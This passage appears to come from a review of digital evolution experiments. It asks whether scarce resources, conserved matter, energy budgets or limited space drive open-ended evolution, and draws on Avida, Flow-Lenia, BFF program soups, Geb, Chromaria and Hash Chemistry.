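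Abundance does not guarantee complexity either. At the highest inflow, Chow and colleagues also got a single dominant species, but it performed only simple functions. This was because they rewarded every resource equally per unit, so an organism with plenty of an easy resource gained no advantage by evolving a difficult function. Lenski and colleagues gave much larger rewards for difficult functions.

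Walker (2012), in *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, combined the two designs. Difficult functions earned larger rewards, but each reward also depended on how much of that function's resource was left. EQU evolved in 67 of 200 populations with unlimited resources, and in 167 of 200 with an inflow of 100 units per update. Limited resources were not necessary for this complex function to evolve, but they made it much more likely.

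Walker's results don't fit well with the obvious explanation that a more diverse population explores more possible programs. Diversity was highest at an inflow of about 10, but EQU evolved most often at 100. Walker also ran populations in which the software recorded every mutation that produced EQU and then replaced it with a different mutation, so EQU could never spread. The last column of the table gives the median rate at which mutations producing EQU appeared.

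| Inflow of each resource | Functions per organism (median) | Populations evolving EQU, of 200 | The same, if organisms are paid for at most three functions | EQU mutations per 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 129 | 122 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 6 | 167 | 131 | 28.6 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 67 | 17 | 3.6 |

The most diverse populations, at an inflow of 10, produced EQU mutations about as rarely as those with unlimited resources. As a group they performed the full range of functions, but the typical organism performed only two. EQU has to evolve within a single genome, so simpler functions do little to help when they are spread across different species. Limiting rewards to at most three functions per organism removed most of the advantage of an inflow of 100 over 10, which supports this explanation.

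Limited resources also help because they make it cheaper to give up old functions. In Walker's design, an organism absorbs 0.25 per cent of a resource pool, up to 1 unit, and performing the function multiplies its speed by

2^(difficulty × units absorbed)

Difficulty runs from 1 for NAND to 5 for EQU. A mutation might let an organism perform EQU but destroy its ability to perform NOR and XOR, which both have a difficulty of 4. With unlimited resources, the organism gains a factor of 32 and loses two factors of 16, so it runs at one-eighth of its former speed. Now suppose other organisms have drawn the NOR and XOR pools down to 100 units each and left the EQU pool untouched. Before the mutation, the organism absorbed only 0.25 units for each old function, so each only doubled its speed. It now loses a factor of 4, gains a factor of 32, and runs eight times as fast as before.

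Such trades did happen: of the 167 mutations that established EQU at an inflow of 100, 50 would have been useless or harmful if resources had been unlimited. Walker then raised the reward for EQU under unlimited resources so high that it was worth losing every other function to get it, and the number of populations that evolved EQU rose from 67 to 100. The penalty for trading functions therefore explains only part of the gap between limited and unlimited resources.

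This is good evidence that depletable resources can help adaptation, and equally good evidence that complex functions can evolve without them. It does not show that evolution can work without any scarcity, because even organisms whose rewards never ran out were still competing for space and processor time.

### A steady number of species

A limited supply can maintain several species without producing endless novelty. Olson, Mirmomeni and colleagues (2013), in *Evolved digital ecosystems*, repeated Chow and colleagues' set-up at an inflow of 10, with 100 runs of a million updates each. The runs averaged 3.55 species, almost the same as in the original experiment, even though they were two and a half times as long.

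In other runs, Olson and colleagues killed most of the population halfway through, in some cases leaving one organism alive. By the end, the number of species had recovered to about its usual level, and the populations were using the resources in similar proportions. The species in the new communities differed from those in the old ones only about as much as an undisturbed community's would have changed over the same period.

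Species in these worlds therefore keep replacing one another while the number of species holds steady. Taylor would call this exploratory novelty, because only nine functions ever bring a reward, and new species can only divide those nine sources of reward in different ways.

Keeping a world between starvation and plenty has not solved this problem so far. *Genesis* (2026) describes a platform without a fitness function, in which organisms must meet a metabolic cost that rises with genome length. The software makes conditions harsher or milder to keep the population's viability between 70 and 90 per cent. No experiment on the platform has yet produced a sustained rise in the complexity of what its organisms do. This is only weak evidence against energy costs in general, because the cost in *Genesis* may itself hold complexity down. The part of the cost that depends on genome length grows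 as length to the power 1.5, so doubling the length multiplies that part by about 2.8.

### Living on waste

Organisms can get past a fixed list of resources by making new ones. In *cross-feeding*, one organism feeds on another's waste. Chow and colleagues cite laboratory populations of *E. coli* that split into distinct types when fed a single sugar, because some of the bacteria released chemicals that others could use.

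In a variation on the earlier example, suppose 100 organisms all use resource A, the only supply is 20 units of A, and each unit consumed leaves half a unit of B as waste. Each organism gets 0.2 units of A. Together they produce 10 units of B, and the first mutant able to use B can absorb a full unit. Its descendants spread until there are about 67 A users and 33 B users, each getting 0.3 units. The one supplied resource now supports two types, the second of which depends on the first type's waste.

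With cross-feeding, the number of species that can coexist depends on the chemicals organisms release as well as those the environment supplies. *Cross-feeding yields high-dimensional chaos and coexistence of species beyond exclusion principle* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model of species that take up and leak chemicals. As its title indicates, more species can coexist in the model than the exclusion principle would allow, and their populations can fluctuate chaotically. The model covers only population dynamics, so it is not evidence about whether evolution will keep producing new species.

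Cross-feeding could not evolve in Chow and colleagues' experiment because its reactions left no by-products. Avida allows reactions to have by-products, but the designer must specify them. The number of niches could keep growing only if organisms could evolve reactions whose products nobody had listed in advance.

The designer must also decide how much energy the waste provides. If each unit of A left a full unit of B, and each unit of B left a full unit of A, two species could feed each other forever without any further supply. Real organisms can recycle matter this way, but they still need a new supply of usable energy.

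## What changes when matter is conserved

Cross-feeding lets organisms reuse material that others discard. Some artificial worlds go further and fix the total amount of material, so growth in one place means loss in another. This rule, called *conservation of matter*, creates competition even if moving, copying and staying alive use no energy.

In a world of 1,000 blocks where each organism contains 10, at most 100 organisms can exist at once. When they hold all the blocks, a new organism can form only from blocks released by a death or taken from a living neighbour. Avida's limit of one organism per cell has a similar effect, but there a large organism takes up no more room than a small one. With a fixed stock of matter, smaller bodies leave material for more offspring. With several kinds of block, a shortage of one kind can also limit every organism that needs it.

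However, organisms must share the stock of matter for conservation to make them compete. *Conservation is not an ecology*, an essay about a digital evolution project called Substrate, describes a version in which the software accounted for every packet of resource exactly, yet the organisms did not compete because the software made a separate packet for each of them. In the corrected version, five new packets arrived at each time step for all the organisms to share. Over 20 steps, organisms took 91 packets and found nothing 14 times.

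### Running out of symbols

In *Conservation of Matter Increases Evolutionary Activity*, Hickinbotham and Stepney (2015) tested the effect of conserving matter in Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are strings of symbols that bind and copy one another. Each symbol is a program instruction. Stringmol had previously limited only energy, so parasites, which other molecules copy but which copy nothing in return, could multiply indefinitely. The new version had a fixed number of each symbol. Copying a molecule took symbols from a common pool, and decaying molecules returned theirs.

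The EvoEvo Project's *Computational reflective run-time platform* (2016), a later report from the same university, gives more of the numbers. In one experiment every symbol was equally common, and the researchers varied the concentration from 1,000 to 3,000, with 100 runs at each level. They measured evolutionary activity by how much different types of molecule increased their share of the population. Activity was highest at an intermediate concentration. With too few symbols the molecules died out, and with plenty there was little pressure on them to change. This resembles the peak that Chow and colleagues found when they varied the resource supply in Avida.

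Hickinbotham and Stepney then kept the total number of symbols at this best level and ran 25 searches for the mixture that produced the most activity. The best searches reached scores of 350 to 400, whereas no run with equal numbers of each symbol had reached 200. Different searches settled on different mixtures, but in many of the best ones the symbol for copying was scarce, even though no molecule can reproduce without it.

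To check whether this scarcity mattered, they took the best mixture, made its four rarest symbols ten times as common, and ran it 20 more times. Activity was moderate in every run. With the original mixture it had varied much more, and the molecules had been more likely both to die out and to become diverse. Since the same mixture can give such different results, some of the highest scores in the search probably came from lucky runs. But activity fell when the rare symbols were made more common, which is good evidence that their scarcity had contributed to it.

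It may have contributed through mutation rather than competition, though. If a new molecule needs three copy symbols and the pool contains only two, it must either lack one or have something else in its place. The EvoEvo Project report treats mutations caused by shortages as an advantage, because the mutation rate rises automatically when resources run short. However, the experiments cannot separate the effect of competition for symbols from the effect of more copying errors. One could separate them by raising the error rate in a world with plenty of symbols until it matched the rate under scarcity.

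### Growth from nothing in Lenia

Lenia is a family of continuous cellular automata, which are grids whose cells take graded values and change according to local rules. It derives from Conway's Game of Life, where each cell is either on or off. At each step, a Lenia cell takes a weighted average of the values around it. A growth function turns that average into a number between −1 and 1, and the cell adds a small fraction of that number to its own value, which must stay between 0 and 1. Some settings of these rules produce compact patterns, called creatures by researchers, that glide, repair themselves or divide.

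Ordinary Lenia does not conserve matter. If a cell has a value of 0.3 and a growth number of 0.5, and each step adds one-tenth of the growth number, the cell's new value is 0.35, and no other cell loses the extra 0.05. A pattern can therefore spread across the whole grid without taking material from anywhere.

This caused trouble when Chan (2023), in *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata*, tried to evolve Lenia creatures without an outside program selecting them. He used a grid of 512 by 1,024 cells and stored the rule settings locally, as genes, so that different species could live side by side. Each run began with a few copies of a self-replicating creature. Mutations then altered the genes in small patches.

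Chan also tried to restrain patterns that spread too far. His software treated empty space as a source of "oxygen" that could reach only a certain depth into a pattern. Where the oxygen couldn't reach, the software changed the genes in a direction that usually slows growth.

| | Normal mutation rate | Five times the normal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No oxygen penalty | Copies of the first creature filled the world, with no sign of further evolution | Many new patterns appeared, then a flickering "goo" took over |
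| Oxygen penalty | Variants of the first creature appeared, then everything died or slower-spreading patterns took over | Sturdier versions of the slower-spreading patterns soon took over |

Chan called the runs partially successful because some went through a creative period. The creatures were already competing for space, so scarcity of space was not enough to sustain evolution in these runs. It favoured the patterns that filled space fastest, and when Chan penalised those, others evolved that avoided the penalty.

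His suggestions for improving the system included conserving matter, which should remove exploding patterns without a special penalty, and adding a requirement to collect food or energy, which might encourage more complex behaviour. He also warned that conservation might limit the system's creativity.

### Moving matter instead of making it

A cellular automaton can conserve matter if each cell only divides up what it already has. Papadopoulos and Guichard (2025), in *MaCE*, describe a particularly simple way to do this. Each cell has an affinity *A*, which measures how attractive it is to matter. At every step, a cell shares all its matter among the nine cells of the three-by-three block around it, including itself. The share that goes to cell *j* is

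e^(βAⱼ) / Σₖ e^(βAₖ)

where the sum runs over the same nine cells. The number β sets how strongly matter prefers attractive places, and at β = 0 it simply spreads out evenly. Suppose a cell holds 12 units, one of the nine cells has a weight of 4, and the other eight have a weight of 1. The attractive cell gets 4 units and the others get 1 each. The shares always add up to the whole, so the total cannot change.

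*Flow-Lenia*, an earlier system, does something similar. It calculates Lenia's growth number but uses it as an affinity, and matter flows towards cells with higher affinity. A second force pushes matter away from crowded places. The matter from each cell lands on a small square, and each cell under that square receives a share in proportion to how much of the square overlaps it. Papadopoulos and Guichard note that Flow-Lenia can lose some matter when flows are very fast, unless the software caps their speed.

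Conservation made creatures much easier to find. *Flow-Lenia* compares 105 random settings in Lenia and Flow-Lenia. Most produced patterns that vanished or exploded in Lenia, but compact patterns in Flow-Lenia. When Papadopoulos and Guichard applied their own rule to Lenia, about 83 of 100 random settings produced moving creatures, as judged by eye. Some settings supported dozens of kinds, whereas ordinary Lenia usually supports only one per setting. Chan's worry about creativity therefore looks mistaken, at least for individual creatures.

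### Genes that travel with matter

Flow-Lenia tracks where matter goes, so it can attach information to that matter. Each piece carries some of the settings that determine how it behaves, and these act as its genes. If 0.6 units with one set of genes and 0.3 units with another flow into the same cell, the software picks one set at random, favouring the larger amount. If it picks the first set, all 0.9 units then carry those genes, so the first set gains the 0.3 units that the second loses.

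In the basic version, which has no food, a creature can grow only by converting other creatures' matter, and it has to protect its own matter while doing so. Pure defense is also risky, because random mutations strike patches of the grid, and one could wipe out a species that occupies only a small area.

The designer sets the rule for choosing between genes, and that rule affects how evolution goes. Averaging the two sets would make all the creatures more alike over time. Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, introduced a rule that also depends on how well each set of genes suits the place where it arrives, so a small amount of well-suited matter can hold out against a larger amount of invading matter. Of the rules they tried, this one produced the most evolutionary activity. The total amount of matter stayed fixed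 under every rule, so conservation alone does not determine how much evolutionary activity a world will have.

Flow-Lenia shows some evidence of competition. If different sets of genes did not displace one another, doubling the mutation rate should double the number of sets present. In the experiments, the number less than doubled. It also grew quickly at the start of a run and then stayed fairly steady.

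Conserving matter stopped patterns from growing out of nothing, but competition did not prevent a few species from taking over. Chan describes an unpublished run by Erwan Plantec, one of Flow-Lenia's developers, that started with 144 species on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Some species seemed to help one another, but by the later stages a few species and alliances dominated the grid.

### Adding food

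*Flow-Lenia* also reports a direct test of whether a need for food increases evolution. In the food version, every creature steadily lost matter, and patches of food appeared at random. A creature could turn food into matter by touching it, or still take matter from other creatures. In a third version, called dissipative, the software regularly deleted patches of matter and added new creatures with random genes in one corner of the world. The researchers ran each version five times for 500,000 steps.

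When the researchers divided evolutionary activity by the total amount of matter, the basic version had the highest average. The food version had caught up by the end, but the dissipative version was far behind. Without this adjustment, the order was reversed, with the dissipative version highest and the basic version lowest. The adjustment was needed because the measure rises with the amount of matter in a world, and neither modified version kept that amount constant.

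Diversity also showed no lasting benefit from food. It rose faster with food than without, but then levelled off, while in the basic version it kept growing steadily. The researchers measured diversity by the distances between sets of genes, which could drift apart without limit, so the steady growth might reflect drift in the genes' values more than new ways of life. The same problem makes the dissipative version's low diversity hard to interpret, since the software kept adding creatures from the original, narrower range of genes.

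These results count against the idea that needing food always speeds up evolution. They are weaker evidence about the effect of food itself, because in the food version creatures had to eat and the total amount of matter was also no longer fixed.

Papadopoulos and Guichard avoided this problem by turning all the matter that creatures lost back into food, which kept the total amount of matter in food and creatures constant. In one run of about 10,000 steps, an almost stationary species with a red core formed early on. Because it did not move to find food, it shrank, and as it shrank it expelled the core. The remaining part was highly mobile and spread across the world, eating and dividing. Eating sometimes restored some of the red material, which froze a creature in place until it lost enough matter to start moving again.

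This shows that steady losses can favour foraging. The creatures did not evolve, however, because they all followed the same rules and had no genes to pass on. Each new one had to change from stationary to mobile for itself. Giving Flow-Lenia's creatures recycled food while keeping their genes would be a fairer test of whether the need to eat increases evolution.

### Why recycled matter is not an energy supply

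If each organism in the world of 1,000 blocks lives for 50 steps and 100 organisms are alive, two die per step on average and release 20 blocks, which is enough to build two more. After a million steps, organisms will have used blocks 20 million times, but the world will still contain 1,000 blocks, so it can keep going forever without new material.

Now suppose that placing a block uses one unit of energy, which cannot be reused. The organisms need 20 units per step to maintain their numbers. If the world starts with 1,000 units and receives no more, births stop after 50 steps, and everything is dead 50 steps later. With an inflow of 10 units per step, only one organism can be born each step, so the population settles at 50 and half of the blocks lie unused. With an inflow of 40, the blocks limit the population to 100. Either matter or energy can therefore limit the population, depending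 on which runs short first.

The two rules also favour different organisms. Conservation rewards holding on to matter or taking it from others, but an organism loses nothing by sitting still or by moving its own blocks around pointlessly. An energy budget penalises both, because upkeep and actions use energy. Many Flow-Lenia patterns are static or slow. In the run with recycled food, the stationary species lost out only because Papadopoulos and Guichard had added steady decay.

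In one respect, conservation makes survival easier. A creature in ordinary Lenia can vanish after a small disturbance, so it depends on its own activity to keep its pattern going. In Flow-Lenia, a creature's matter cannot disappear, which makes it inherently more robust, according to the *Flow-Lenia* paper. Adams, Jacopin and colleagues (2024) write in *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution* that a model's constraints are usually maintained by something outside the system, whereas living cells maintain their own membranes. The *Nidus Design Document* describes organisms as structures that need a continual input of energy and matter to stay organised, and a rule that preserves matter automatically does not create that need.

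Recycled food comes closer to doing so, since creatures gain it by foraging and shrink without it. But it has no outside source. The food that arrives is exactly what creatures have lost, so an experimenter cannot vary the inflow independently, as Chow and colleagues could in Avida. The software also turns waste into food without using up anything in the simulated world.

Worlds like the basic version of Flow-Lenia could still provide a counterexample to the energy-flow claim, because they have competition but no simulated energy. Flow-Lenia has not provided one yet. Its activity rose at a roughly constant rate throughout the runs, but the measure counts even a tiny genetic difference as a new species. More interestingly, Michel and colleagues found larger structures when they reran some worlds on bigger grids, including some wider than the entire original grid. It is not clear whether those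 structures evolved or just needed more room to form.

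## Evolution in worlds with no energy to gather

Some worlds have neither food nor conserved matter. In most of them, space is the only thing that can run short, and that scarcity is enough for natural selection.

### Selection by finite room

Suppose a computer's memory holds 1,000 programs, and 10 of them copy themselves 10 per cent faster than the rest. In each generation every program makes copies, and the computer then deletes programs at random until 1,000 remain. The deletions favour neither type, so the ratio of fast programs to slow ones grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation on average. It starts at 1 to 99 and has to reach 1 to 1 before the fast type makes up half of the population. The number of generations this takes is

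ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

After another 48 generations, the fast type makes up 99 per cent.

Luck matters while a type is rare. If the number of surviving offspring per program follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1, a line founded by one fast program dies out about 82 per cent of the time. With ten founders, all ten lines die out about 14 per cent of the time.

In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) studied evolution in Avida among programs that received processor time without having to gather it. They generated 3 billion random programs and found 170 that could copy themselves and whose offspring could do the same. Each of the 170 then evolved for 1,000 generations in populations of 3,600, where organisms competed for a limited number of places and could do better only by copying faster. Most lines more than doubled their fitness, but about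 3 per cent did not, so being able to replicate doesn't guarantee being able to adapt.

### Programs that start copying themselves

LaBar and colleagues picked out the replicators before evolution began. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead let random programs interact to see whether replicators would appear. Their "soup" contained 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Each string is a program in BFF, an extension of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers along the string, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or mark the ends of a loop.

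In each round, or epoch, the software does the following:

1. It pairs strings at random.
2. It joins each pair into a single string of 128 bytes.
3. It runs the result as a program, which stops by itself or after reading 8,192 characters.
4. It cuts the string in half again and returns both halves to the soup.

Code and data share the same string, so a program can rewrite itself and its partner. The software also changes a few bytes at random, but it never scores the programs. If a string happens to contain code that copies the whole string onto its partner, the result is two copies of that string.

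Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup. Random bytes hardly compress, whereas thousands of copies of one string compress very well. They did 1,000 runs of each of these versions:

| Version | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,000 | About 40% |
| Standard, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| One hand-written replicator added at the start | 128 | 22% |
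| No random mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |

The early stop suggests that few soups contained a successful replicator at the start. The hand-written replicator shows how easily a working one can be lost. Half the time it is the second string in its pair, and the first string's code may overwrite it. The last version shows that random mutation is not necessary.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Two years later a team with some of the same members revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs a program with random partners, five times in succession on several separate strings, and checks whether most of its bytes persist. This let them record the first replicator in a soup even if it soon disappeared. It appeared after an average of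 5 million programs. They then generated programs at random, with no interaction at all:

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 also made common | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two pointers exactly one string apart. The comparison favors random search because the last two mixtures rely on knowing which bytes are useful. Even so, it shows that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find a first replicator.

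A replicator still needs interaction to take over, because it can spread only by overwriting other strings. When Knierim and colleagues also blocked certain kinds of copying that combine pieces of code, replicators kept appearing but no longer took over the soup.

The takeover is a case of selection caused by limited space. The number of strings never changes, so every new copy destroys something else. The limit of 8,192 characters also constrains programs, since one too slow to finish copying within it leaves an incomplete copy. But every pair has the same limit, and a program that stops early can't save the unused part for later, as it could with an energy budget. *Tapes Together Strong* describes a soup where running instructions does use up energy.

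Adaptation can continue after the first replicators take over. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 16-byte strings on a simulated Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. The first replicators used its stack, a temporary storage area, to write into the neighbouring string, and several variants coexisted. Later replicators used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and they replaced the earlier types. The researchers call their evidence for this growing complexity anecdotal, and they did not measure whether novelty continued.

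Whether replicators appear depends heavily on the programming language. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. No replicator appeared by itself in SUBLEQ, or in a variant with a 25-byte replicator, even after billions of executions. But when the researchers added one by hand, its copies often took over. SUBLEQ soups therefore lacked only a first replicator for selection to begin, and the difference between the languages was not due to energy.

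### A test that has nothing to do with food

A world can also put pressure on its inhabitants by making them pass a test before they reproduce. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, call this a *minimal criterion*, a pass-or-fail condition with no extra reward for doing better. They proposed that open-ended evolution needs four things:

1. Organisms must meet a minimal criterion that is hard enough to rule out trivial ones.
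2. New organisms must create new ways of meeting it.
3. Organisms must decide for themselves where and how to interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the design may cap how large or complex they can become.

On Earth, an organism meets the criterion by building a working reproductive system, which requires food. Soros and Stanley illustrate the second condition with giraffes, which could not have evolved before there were trees. They built Chromaria to show that a world very unlike Earth could meet all four conditions.

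A creature in Chromaria starts at the centre of a flat world with coloured borders. It senses the colours just around and ahead of it, and a neural network controls its movement. It has 200 time steps and one chance to "plant" itself. It succeeds if the mix of colours in its body is close to the mix it senses, and otherwise the software removes it. Successful planters stay in the world permanently, so each one changes where later creatures can plant.

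Creatures that plant successfully join a queue of at most 100 parents, which reproduce in turn. A newcomer to a full queue pushes out the oldest member, so there is competition for places, and therefore survival pressure, without any energy. Soros and Stanley say that there is no explicit competition, because every creature that plants will get a turn, but one family can still displace another. Suppose two families each have 20 parents in the queue, and the first family's offspring plant successfully half of the time and the second's a quarter of the time. The first adds 10 new parents per round and the second adds 5, so the first gradually displaces the second.

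To test the second condition, Soros and Stanley made the creatures invisible to one another, which left only the original borders and background to match. They compared ten runs altered this way with ten normal runs, each lasting 50,000 reproductions. The population spread and new colour groups appeared in every normal run, but neither happened in the altered runs. The creatures' paths also varied more in normal runs. The average variance in position was 1,273 in normal runs and 380 in altered runs in one world, and 1,579 and 625 in another world with different borders.

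This is good evidence that variety in Chromaria depends on creatures creating opportunities for each other. It is weaker evidence about endless novelty, because the study measured how widely creatures roam, and removing the second condition directly restricts where they can succeed. The minimal criterion applied in all 20 runs. Soros removed it only in the later work that Dolson and colleagues assessed. Change and novelty depended on it there too.

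### Geb

Channon's Geb is the strongest case of continuing evolution in a world without energy, because it passed the shadow-corrected activity test. Its agents live on a 20 by 20 grid, with at most one agent per square. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* lists the only five things they can do: mate with the agent in front, kill it, turn left, turn right or move forward. None of these actions uses up any resource, and there is nothing to eat. An agent dies when another kills it or when a newborn takes its square.

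Each agent's genes contain rules for growing a neural network, which takes its input from the networks of nearby agents. Every run starts with genomes one bit long. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to mate and kill at the same time. Signals from one another kept its members turning. "Rebels" then evolved. Their networks responded to the same signals, and they could turn towards a circling agent and hold their direction while attacking it. Agents now had to adapt mainly to one another, although no food web connected them.

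For the activity test, Channon counted the parts of genes that agents used in growing their networks. He did 20 runs, and a typical one lasted 6 million time steps and included over 580 million births. Activity grew without bound in 17 of them. In two, the population nearly died out, and in the last, a harmful gene spread through the only remaining species. Channon blames the small population for all three failures.

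"Unbounded" here refers only to activity, which grew because useful components lasted longer and longer while new ones kept appearing. The number of different components stayed limited, because 400 squares have room for only one or two species at a time.

Complexity has been harder to increase. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon measures an agent's complexity by counting the different genes that help to build its network. He varied the length of the world from 10 to 80 squares and the maximum number of neurons from 20 to 160, and ran each combination 20 times. Complexity levelled off when he raised only one of these limits but kept rising when he raised both together. The rise was only logarithmic, so each doubling of the limits added about the same amount. If a doubling added one gene, 20 more genes would require a world with room for about a million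 times as many agents. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) treats faster growth as an open problem.

More room therefore allows more complexity in Geb, but the computation required rises steeply. Channon did not add a food requirement, so the experiments don't show whether one would help.

### The same kind of test in a world with energy

The Tree of Life Simulation, which de Pinho and Sinapayen tested, is a useful comparison because it has an energy budget but failed the shadow-corrected test. Its agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, and the software continually adds random agents to a central area, which supplies the others with prey.

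The Tree of Life Simulation should do better than Geb if an energy budget is the decisive ingredient, but the two worlds also differ in many other ways. A gene in the Tree of Life Simulation is either a number, such as a top speed or a maximum age, or a sensor that detects a certain range of such numbers in other agents. An agent always tries to eat whatever it detects in its cell. Mutation can produce new numbers forever, but it has few ways to produce a new kind of behaviour. Geb's genes build entire networks, so mutation has more ways to change behaviour there. This may explain the difference in results better than energy does.

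### Hash Chemistry

A world can also produce novelty for a long time without its organisms becoming more interesting. In the latest model that *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) describes, an organism is a cluster of touching cells on a square grid. Each cell is empty or has one of many types, usually 1,000. A hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into an arbitrary-looking number, gives every possible cluster a score. The software repeatedly picks two occupied cells at random and compares the scores of the clusters they belong to. It then copies the higher-scoring cluster over the other one's location, and some cells die or mutate during copying.

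Space on the grid is the scarce resource. Horiguchi and Sayama recorded how many distinct patterns had replicated and how large they were. On grids up to about 300 cells wide, the typical organism stayed at two or three cells throughout runs of 20,000 steps, but the number of distinct patterns kept rising, with no clear sign of levelling off.

Evolution could keep finding new patterns for a very long time without producing anything more complex than a three-cell cluster. Three touching cells can form 20 different arrangements, counting rotations separately, and each cell can have any of 1,000 types, so there are 20 × 1,000³, or 20 billion, possible three-cell patterns.

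On larger grids the organisms did grow, but in about half of the runs, or slightly more, on grids at least 320 cells wide, a single structure grew to cover around 65 per cent of the world. This happened because the software picks contestants by cell. If 100 cells are occupied, a cluster of 50 has a 75 per cent chance of being in the next contest, while a cluster of two has about a 4 per cent chance. Larger clusters therefore get more chances to copy themselves, even when their scores are unremarkable.

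Small grids had avoided this only because their edges cut off parts of a growing structure. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges so that nothing was cut off, a giant took over in 29 of 30 runs, including runs on the smaller grids. So limited space can favour larger structures, depending on how the software allocates chances to reproduce.

They increased variety by deciding some contests with a hash of both clusters together, so A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. Using this rule in about 40 per cent of contests produced the greatest number of distinct patterns. Using it in every contest kept the organisms small and simple, because no pattern was consistently better than the others.

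### Evolvability without competition

In all these worlds, some types are better than others at holding or taking places. Lehman and Stanley (2013) removed even that advantage in *Evolvability Is Inevitable* and asked whether evolvability could still increase. They use "evolvability" to mean an organism's capacity to produce offspring that differ from it in heritable ways.

In their simplest model, an organism has only a position on a grid of niches (ways of life) and a probability that mutation will move it to a neighbouring niche. This probability, its evolvability, starts at 0.05 and occasionally mutates up or down. All organisms start in the same niche and reproduce at random. Average evolvability across the population does not change, but the more evolvable organisms move further and spread over more niches.

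This can look like progress when there is none. Suppose 80 organisms with an evolvability of 0.045 remain in one niche, while 20 with an evolvability of 0.07 each occupy a separate niche. Average evolvability is still 0.05 across organisms, but about 0.069 across niches. A biologist who sampled one organism from each niche would wrongly conclude that evolvability had risen.

Evolvability did rise in a second version, where each organism has two offspring but a niche holds only five organisms. The software discards extras without regard to their traits. An organism in a full niche therefore leaves one surviving child on average, while the first organism in an empty niche leaves two. Evolvable organisms are more likely to reach empty niches, so their descendants become more common. Lehman and Stanley found the same trend in simulated robots, where a robot's niche was the part of a maze where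 it ended up.

Lehman and Stanley suggest that evolution may be driven more by expansion into new niches than by competition over limited resources. Their result shows that evolvability can rise without any organism being better than its neighbours at getting resources, but the rise still depends on limited room in each niche. If niches had no limit, every organism would leave two children wherever it lived, and reaching an empty niche would bring no advantage. They also would not expect evolvability to rise if every niche were full at the start.

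Adaptive pressure can also raise evolvability. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment by Barnett and colleagues, who forced bacteria to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated easily and reversibly, which made switching quicker. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found that digital organisms in changing environments evolved higher mutation rates and genomes that could readapt quickly to earlier conditions. But *The variability of evolvability* reports that the outcome depends heavily on how genes affect fitness, so a changing environment doesn't always make populations more evolvable.

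### Absent energy or free energy?

Evolution does not need an energy budget. Programs in the BFF soup and agents in Geb reproduce with variation and displace one another without having to gather or save anything.

These worlds can fairly be described as having an unlimited supply of energy, since every agent in Geb gets to act at every time step. The experiments therefore cannot show that evolution works without any flow of energy. They do show that it can work when organisms don't have to gather energy and can't run short of it. But a free supply of energy cannot explain why some worlds stalled and others didn't, because the worlds that stalled had it too.

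The scarcity claim survives, since something could run short in every one of these worlds.

| World | What can run short | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| BFF soup | Strings to overwrite, and steps in which to copy | Takeovers by replicators |
| Chromaria | Matching places to plant, and places in the queue | Variety of paths |
| Geb | Squares | Gene parts that lasted longer than chance would explain |
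| Tree of Life Simulation | Energy from other agents | Trait values that lasted longer than chance would explain |
| Hash Chemistry | Cells on the grid | Distinct patterns that replicated, and their size |

The evidence on endless novelty is less decisive. Geb comes closest to refuting the need for an energy supply, because new adaptive components kept appearing for as long as Channon ran it. But he counted pieces of genes, and useful new pieces may keep appearing without producing new kinds of organism. Hash Chemistry's new patterns are even weaker evidence, since most of them could be rearrangements of three cells.

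### Novelty and intelligence

From the start, Channon wanted to evolve intelligence. He argued in his master's thesis (Channon, 1996) that nobody can specify what intelligence is, so researchers should stop using a fitness function (a formula that scores each individual) and let intelligence emerge. In *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*, Channon and Damper likewise wanted natural selection among simple agents to produce increasingly social intelligence.

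Evolution in Geb has made some progress towards intelligence. Channon reports that its organisms follow, flee and mimic one another, and the rebels' use of their enemies' signals is a real, if simple, case of exploiting information about others. Chromaria's creatures can find a matching place by sight, using networks with up to 30,448 connections. The replicators in the BFF soup only copy themselves, and the giant entities in Hash Chemistry are notable only for their size.

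These behaviours are not general problem-solving. Following and fleeing are useful in Geb because other agents mate and kill, and Channon did not test whether the same networks could learn or cope with a different task. The networks keep growing during an agent's life, but they could not have learned by adjusting the strength of their connections, because every connection has the same fixed strength. One could test whether the lack of hunger holds these agents back by evolving two populations with the same kind of network, making only one of them feed itself, and then giving both problems that are new to them.

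## When computing itself costs energy

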